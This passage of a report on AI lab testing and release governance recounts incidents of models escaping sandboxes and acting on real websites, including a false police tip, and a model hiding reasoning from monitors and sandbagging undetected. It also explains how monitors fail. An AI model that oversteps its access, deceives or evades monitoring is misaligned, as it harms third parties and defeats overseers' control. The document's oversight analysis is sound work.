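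In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. The open connection was still a mistake, so both the people who run the sandboxes and the people who train the models have something to fix.

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a live monitor that blocks an attempt to leave a sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules:

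- no internet access by default, with a check of the set-up before every evaluation
- a check that each task has a solution
- limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment
- live monitoring by someone or something that knows what the model may do

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, during an automated test on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The test didn't involve hacking. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They didn't prohibit sending forms. The news coverage doesn't identify which Anthropic team wrote the instructions or which was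 supposed to monitor the test.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, and police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The public accounts don't separate the time Anthropic took to notice the tip from the time it took to report it, so it isn't clear whether its monitoring or its reporting process was slower.

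Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, including some US government sites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified each agency. It also began changing its training and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

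Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and filling in web forms is an ordinary task. A lab that reserves its strictest supervision for strong models and hacking tests would probably have missed this case. The August rules for partners are similarly limited to evaluations related to cybersecurity. It would be safer to set the level of supervision by what a test can reach.

### Checks before and during a test

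Every test environment, including any that a partner builds, should have one named owner. The owner writes down what the model may access, who is watching and whom to call, and keeps a record of odd events. According to The Decoder, METR has asked labs to log such incidents systematically. With a log at OpenAI, the same person might have seen the May sighting, the June alert and the July outage.

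Having an owner for the test environment is not enough without the other checks, as one of AISI's tests showed. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since changed that practice.

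Someone outside the evaluation team should verify the isolation, because the evaluators have results to deliver and may already have told the model that it has no internet access. Before each evaluation, a member of the security staff could try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox. This check would very likely have caught all four of Anthropic's open connections, but not the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, so a red team should also attack the sandbox. Anthropic now asks partners to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision, before an evaluation begins. This leaves much of the checking to the company running the test, so somebody else should repeat it for the riskiest tests.

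Some abilities are hard to measure in a completely isolated environment. An email assistant can be tested with a fake mail server, but a browsing agent may behave differently on copies of websites. When a test needs the real internet, labs have to rely more on live monitoring.

Mitigation engineers are the natural choice to build that monitoring. The evaluation team would supply a list of permitted actions, and alerts would go to security staff. The monitoring should use network records as well as the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran its new monitors over the old incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, it classified everything as simulated.

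The person who receives an alert needs the authority to stop the run without asking the evaluation team. Some stops will be false alarms, which waste computing time and frustrate people who have deadlines, but a test can usually run again. Restarting should require a second person who isn't waiting for the results and who knows why the alarm went off. Under these rules, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the run on June 27, two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and somebody would have had to explain the message board before the tests resumed.

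## What reaches the people who decide on release

When a model is nearly ready, the red team has a folder of transcripts, the evaluation team has hundreds of scores, and the engineers have a list of what they changed. The executives who decide on the launch can't read it all, so they read a report. At the largest labs, the safety framework sets out, more or less clearly, who has to approve it.

These frameworks cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A leaked payslip is far below that threshold, so OpenAI would assess the email assistant's flaw through whatever other checks it applies to a product launch. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would also have fallen below the threshold.

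### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, with two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented threat, so OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

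The evidence comes in two documents. One, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of automated tests and any observations that affect how to read them. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. It still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model.

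The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen and matches each to the safeguards against it. It also covers how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any notable limits of the evidence.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. After reading the Capabilities Report, the group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by human experts or a laboratory study. After reading the Safeguards Report, it can recommend release, recommend stronger safeguards, or ask for more tests of the existing ones.

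The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. But a launch doesn't need the board's approval, so the board has to hear about a problem early enough to use that power.

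A reasonable case for this arrangement is that one person is clearly accountable and a committee can't delay a product forever by asking for another study. The weakness is that the leaders who want a launch control the committee seats of the people whose job is to challenge it.

It is also unclear who writes up the evidence. In the framework's first version, from 2023, OpenAI assigned the Preparedness team to run evaluations and compile reports, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI doesn't say who writes either report. In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Seven months later, it divided the work among leaders for different subjects.

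AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified", partly because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it has to be that its safeguards work. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two honest people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether they do.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets a lower bar for harm, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If OpenAI had approved the email assistant on the condition that it couldn't write to new addresses, a product manager who wanted to remove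 that limit a year later could learn from this record that the approval depended on it.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic used to tie each level of capability to a set of required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped this approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations even if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

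*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, says the move away from hard commitments will probably upset some people, but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Before the change, someone reviewing a release could ask whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether the required safeguards were in place. Now the reviewer must mostly judge whether a written argument is convincing, so it matters more who writes the argument and who gets to criticise it.

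Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for the model can go ahead. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

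They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The extra approval makes sense because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument very attractive. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but it wouldn't need the board's approval.

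Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant release decisions.

Outside review usually comes after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but the two executives would already have approved it.

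The policy is stronger on openness inside the company. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but it does not check whether the company's conclusions were right.

### Google's governance bodies

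The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google makes it generally available only after the appropriate corporate governance body has judged the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

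This formally gives Google's reviewers more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the release has to wait for their approval. In practice, their power depends largely on who they are and whether they are also responsible for the product's launch date.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the evidence | Staff whom the framework doesn't name | Internal subject experts | DeepMind staff |
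| Who challenges it | The Safety Advisory Group, sometimes with outside experts | Other staff, and usually outside experts | The governance body that reviews the safety case |
| Who can stop a release | The chief executive or a designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The governance body |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, through its ordinary power over the chief executive | Presumably senior Google executives |

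METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three labs' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment but stated only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given their boards a role in the procedure. None of the three frameworks gives the red team or the evaluation team the power to stop a release.

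### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the repaired email assistant fails on 6 of 300 test emails. In five of them it moves a meeting, and in the sixth it sends the whole company's payroll file to a stranger. The line "failure rate reduced from 8% to 2%" would be accurate, but an executive who read only that line would not know to ask about the payroll file.

Published figures have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't show whether the model gave a few vague hints in the remaining cases or a working attack on a hospital's network. OpenAI's other safeguards might have caught some of those answers. Still, people deciding on a release should see the worst failure in full, next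 to the average.

Unexpected findings can also be lost before anyone writes a summary. OpenAI's advisory group starts from the automated scores and may recommend no further action if they are all below the preset levels. A red teamer who finds something no automated test covers has to get it into the Capabilities Report as a "noteworthy observation". If nobody adds it, the group has no particular reason to order a deep dive.

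Disagreement is even easier to lose. OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. But its framework doesn't require a record of who disagreed or why, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A unanimous recommendation and one that nearly half the members opposed could therefore look the same to the chief executive. Anthropic handles this better because it sends the internal comments with the Risk Report to the executives and then to the board. That only helps if people write down their objections, which they may prefer not to do a week before a launch. A lab could make this easier by giving the evaluation lead a page in the report that nobody else can edit.

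The report may also describe a different version of the model from the one users get. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that the company has fine-tuned, compressed, or trained to imitate a larger one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures if the original was below the High threshold. OpenAI makes an exception if it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This is sensible for the dangers the framework covers, since a compressed copy is unlikely to be much better at designing a virus. It would be a poor rule for the email assistant, because a smaller model might follow hidden instructions more often than the one the evaluation team tested. The product team might switch to that smaller model to save money.

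The settings around the model can also change. For example, a configuration problem in the deployed version of GPT-5.5 prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's last fix. A release report should therefore identify the exact version and settings the testers used, and list every change since.

### Less time for tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months previously. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of tests. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only after two months.

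OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. A former employee also criticised the company for testing earlier checkpoints and releasing a later version. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the models it released.

The revised Preparedness Framework, released the same month, relied more heavily on automated evaluations to keep up with faster releases. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company had not abandoned tests led by people. A lab that can run its whole test set overnight may test more versions, but automation mainly speeds up the search for dangers that somebody has already described. If a tester needs two months to discover a new danger, the lab can't make up for that time by running the old tests faster.

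Anthropic had a smaller version of the problem in 2024. That October, it admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, according to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The delay had let staff improve their methods for drawing out the model's full ability. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these, a model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged the risk from this to be low. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so staff would not have to rush.

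The internal Capability Report disclosed those gaps, so its readers could discount the scores. Otherwise they would have seen only a reassuringly low number. Apollo, which had just three days with GPT-6 Astra, also warned that its results were not substantial evidence either way. The people deciding on a release should get a list of planned but unfinished tests, because a table of results doesn't show which tests are missing.

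A worrying result can still delay a release. In February 2025 Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 10 days, according to TIME, after a controlled trial suggested that the model might help people make biological weapons. The company released it once its staff were satisfied that it was safe enough. Ten days is long enough to recheck an analysis and run some more tests, but probably not to repeat a trial with human participants. The case shows that bad news could reach people willing to delay a launch, but it is weaker evidence that they would have accepted a delay of three months.

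### The slowdown of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, which was still in development. After several days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

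OpenAI applied the threshold cautiously, acting several weeks before it had proof that Astra had crossed it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

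The slowdown had two causes. The first was the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and strengthened its research environments. The second was the finding about Astra, which led to further restrictions. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run and a significant number of other jobs using Astra were still paused. Monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Under the new rules, the safety, security and research teams receive the most urgent alerts and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

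OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first announcement. The company acknowledged delaying parts of the release but did not give the original launch date, so the length of the delay isn't public.

Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is harder to judge. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI halted some of the work, continued smaller training runs under tighter controls, and strengthened its safeguards as it went. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, but the rewrite was still in progress on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Almost four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards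 safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

OpenAI therefore worked out what was safe enough for a Critical model while it had one waiting to launch. Labs set thresholds in advance to avoid having to do this. The standard OpenAI chose may have been good. The company made real sacrifices, and it disclosed the finding within a day, though it could have waited until launch.

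OpenAI also included some bad news in its summary for the public, *Safety overview* (2026). The fifth of the summary's seven main points is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on an evaluation, the monitors did not catch it. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

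None of OpenAI's four posts about Astra between August 7 and September 3 mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board. Readers can't tell whether the group recommended the pauses, whether anyone on it opposed the release, or whether the chief executive followed its advice. The outcome was fairly cautious, but it is weak evidence that the procedure works, because the same executives might have slowed down without it.

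### A safety argument with two reviewers

OpenAI now wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it regards full safety cases as a long-term goal. Anthropic had already tried out a process for writing and reviewing this kind of safety argument. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which might use their access to do hidden damage, for example by planting flaws in code or skewing safety research. Anthropic researchers wrote the argument, its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it externally.

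The report concluded that the risk of sabotage by the models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Both reviewers accepted this conclusion but criticised parts of the argument for it. Such criticism is valuable to the people who decide on release, because the conclusion may stop being right if a new model weakens the remaining reasons for it.

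The reviews did not reverse the conclusion, and they could not have delayed a launch, because customers were already using the models the report covered. Their effect on later procedure is easier to see. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the next one, for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. By then Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached an important threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. A written argument that others can criticize is most useful when test scores are no longer enough to decide the question.

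Two weeks later Anthropic made Risk Reports a regular part of its policy, and in April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The pilot probably contributed to these changes, though Anthropic had other reasons for rewriting the policy. The reviewers still have no veto. To influence a particular launch, they would need to see the draft before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the policy doesn't guarantee that they will.

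## Pressures on the people who test and the people who fix

Release procedures work only if staff report bad news to the people who decide, and concerns about pay, promotions and friendships may discourage them from doing so. Few people at a lab want to ship a dangerous model, but testing and repair involve many small choices, and people tend to do more of whatever their manager notices and praises.

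### What each group gets credit for

AI labs rarely publish how they judge their testers and engineers, so much of the argument that these distortions exist is based on reasoning about incentives. The last column of the table shows what people have observed and what only seems likely.

| Group | What usually earns credit | Likely distortion | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers | Finding something new and alarming | Striking examples crowd out likelier harms | Mostly reasoning, with some support from interviews |
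| Evaluation team | Clean numbers that managers can compare from model to model | Old tests stay in use for too long | Reasoning |
| Mitigation engineers | Lower failure rates on known tests | Repairs fit the test better than they fit real attacks | Reasoning, though companies do report progress this way |
| Product managers | Launching on time | Testers get less time, and late findings are unwelcome | Interviews, news reports and a former employee's account |

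Suppose one red teamer uses invisible text to make the email assistant forward a payslip, and a colleague finds that it sometimes sends replies to the wrong Anna. The payslip attack makes a better story, but the misdirected replies may harm far more people. If managers praise the payslip attack, the team will look for more attacks like it. *Organization Matters* contains a little evidence of this pressure. An outside expert recalled a manager telling the red team to use its imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack that someone had described online. That assumption is risky, since Google released models with a data-extraction flaw that researchers had already reported to OpenAI.

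An evaluation team that adds calendar invitations to its 300 test emails gets a better test, but it can no longer compare the new failure rate with last quarter's. Somebody then has to explain the break in the executives' chart, so the team may prefer to leave the test alone. This is a guess about how people behave, and there is at least one counterexample. OpenAI changed its tests for GPT-6 Astra and warned readers not to compare the scores with earlier ones. The GPT-4o update supports a related worry, that labs will give clean numbers more weight than a tester's vague unease.

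Mitigation engineers can act in good faith and still produce a fix that works only on known attacks. They study the failures they can see, and their manager sees the failure rate fall on those same cases. Microsoft measured the improvement in its Phi-3 models on prompts its red team had used. This shows that companies report progress on known tests, but it isn't evidence about the engineers' motives.

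The evidence is best for launch pressure. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats that cites The New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The account is several steps removed from the original source, but it describes the trade-off between monitoring and speed unusually directly.

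Labs don't always put the launch date first, and OpenAI did slow down in August 2026. Product managers also have a good reason to want thorough tests, because they have to deal with angry users after a bad launch. That reason is weaker when a manager expects to have moved to another job by then, or when the failure is hard to trace. For example, the launch still looks like a success if nobody connects a stolen payslip with the assistant.

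### Seventeen interviews in China

The fullest account of these pressures comes from red teamers in China. For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li of Syracuse University interviewed 17 people who tested generative AI for harm to users or worked closely with people who did. Five were internal red teamers at technology companies, three were engineers who doubled as red teamers, and one was a product manager. Two worked for firms hired to attack other organisations' systems. The rest were five university researchers and an expert in risk and crisis management. The products they worked on included a shopping site, a social media bot, teaching software and a therapy app.

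Eleven participants described red teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. Ren and colleagues call this treating red teaming as "the last pass". A finding that casts doubt on the basic design that late means expensive rework and a delayed launch, so managers may wish the testers had found less, a reaction the study calls organisational resistance.

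One contract red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win, to save trouble later. Another, whose team was attacking weather-forecasting software, said of the leadership, "They want the blue team to win." When the team produced fake disaster warnings, the leadership at first thought they might make good promotional material for social media. Then the testers got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The blue team couldn't fix the flaw because it was in the system's architecture, and the leadership was furious and ordered the testers to stop.

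An engineer who tested an app for trying on make-up and clothes described a milder version. Early results did not meet Apple's App Store standard, which brought a lot of pressure. Staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

These stories are mostly about managers who wanted red teams to find less, though incentives might also lead red teams to exaggerate. Both problems can exist in the same company, and the first may cause the second, since a tester whom managers keep ignoring has good reason to look for something dramatic.

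Ren and colleagues use the word "mediocracy" for companies that deal with the worst cases and stop there. One participant wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list to check a bot that comments on users' posts, and they discussed only what was on the list. This kind of test is easy to score, but it will miss a cruel comment made of ordinary words. An employee of the shopping site said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators were then unlikely to single it out. The therapy app's staff took more care, and arranged for a human counsellor when a test user showed signs of distress.

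The study's third finding is inertia, in which a red team finds little wrong with an unsafe system because of the way the team works. A university researcher explained that red teamers who know how a model's developers trained it tend to look for flaws in that training, and so run into the defences the developers have prepared. Defenders who see a list of attack categories in advance can also strengthen the system against exactly those categories. The red team then comes under pressure to invent new attacks instead of checking thoroughly whether the old ones still work.

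Some participants both attacked systems and worked on defending them. One described a working day of reading about new threats, running attacks, and then writing suggestions for fixes. The engineer on the make-up app simulated attacks with colleagues and then worked out where and how to fix the problems. This avoids a handoff and requires fewer staff, but testers who will have to help with repairs have less reason to look for more flaws.

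Red teams were often junior, too. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted entirely of part-time interns. An intern will find it hard to insist that a senior engineer's system has a serious flaw. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or sexual material. As men left the job of checking AI-generated pornography, managers gave it to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

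The sample limits how far these findings apply. The interviewers recruited people online and then through the participants' contacts. More than half of the participants had under a year of red-teaming experience, and only two were women. The employers are anonymous, and much of the work concerned applications such as shopping and therapy bots, which differ greatly from frontier models. Several findings rest on one or two people's accounts, and nobody from the leadership gave their side of the weather case. The keyword lists also partly reflect Chinese rules about online speech. The finding about resistance to late findings probably generalizes better, because rework is expensive everywhere, but 17 interviews can't show how common such resistance is, even in China.

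### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang was a programme manager who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to three oversight groups, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information and defended their conduct. They added details in posts on X.

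| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
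| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accident within minutes |

OpenAI gives a different account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the firings to METR. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

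The most specific allegation concerns disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned the setting on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. A company can reasonably object to this during an investigation, because nobody can later check what its staff shared. But people who handle sensitive material also use disappearing messages to make leaks less likely. The setting doesn't show whether the researchers were hiding what they shared or guarding against leaks, and it may have destroyed the messages that could have cleared them.

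Korbak and colleagues are more worried about the people who stayed. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been a normal part of the job until the week before. Wang gave a stronger warning on X that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

In OpenAI's internal memo responding to the letter, quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside evaluators, ensure frontier models can still be monitored, and protect open discussion between safety researchers inside and outside the company.

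There is little independent evidence of a chilling effect. The three people who described one had just lost their jobs, and staff who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm it to a reporter. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public letter about pacing AI development, so open disagreement had recently been common. A confidential staff survey would be more informative than either side's statements.

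The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to outside safety organisations even if OpenAI was right about all three. An employee who doesn't know what the researchers did wrong can't tell whether calling METR is safe, so the cautious choice is not to call. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with such organisations, which would help whether or not the firings were justified. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

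### The resignation of the man behind the safety reports

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, two days after news of the firings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events.

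Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that it guarantees periodic failures, and that these get bigger as the systems become more capable. In the practice's defence, users do find problems that testers miss, and OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, though it couldn't undo its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

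*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese retelling of the essay, also includes his example of a safeguard that only partly worked. After OpenAI strengthened its defences that summer, a monitor raised an alarm about a model but did not shut it down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking urgent alerts covered this run, but such a long delay deserves an explanation.

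Robinson blamed the pace of work more than any missing rule. He wrote that staff were always sprinting to the next launch and rarely had time to consider major changes. He said that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had practical experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted labs to borrow methods from those industries, including layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

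His account is valuable because he saw the evidence behind a dozen releases and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. It is still one person's judgement, and he had some responsibility for the system he criticised. But his description of constant sprinting is consistent with the executives' reported answer about shipping on time.

### Protecting people who bring bad news

The easiest remedy is to record disagreements. If the evaluation lead thought the email assistant shouldn't be able to write to new addresses, the release report would include that objection and an answer from whoever overruled it.

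The best-known argument for attaching written objections to launch papers comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, opposed launching in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers were still opposed. A written objection attached to the launch papers would at least have reached them. But one disaster can't show how often such a record would change a decision.

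A record of objections also helps a lab answer questions later. According to the House Democrats, OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Congress did not mention the two employees who had warned about monitoring. With a dated log, the company could have found those warnings in a few minutes. But lawyers can find them too, so a lab that fears lawsuits may encourage its staff to put less in writing.

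A protected channel to the board would let an employee report a finding that a manager has suppressed. Anthropic already accepts anonymous reports that its staff have broken its safety policy. Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal channels help. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that US public companies whose employees made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and lower government fines. Companies that encourage reports may simply be better run, which could explain part of the difference.

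Access to directors doesn't protect anyone by itself. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives and believed they supported it, and OpenAI dismissed him anyway. Anonymity also offers little protection in a small team, where everyone can guess who knew about the payslip. The board could offer more protection by requiring management to explain any dismissal of a safety employee to the board's safety committee before the dismissal takes effect.

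Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has given some legal protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

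The law would not have helped everyone in these examples. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so a leaked payslip doesn't count. It also doesn't list METR among the recipients to whom employees can make protected reports. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason, such as mishandling information.

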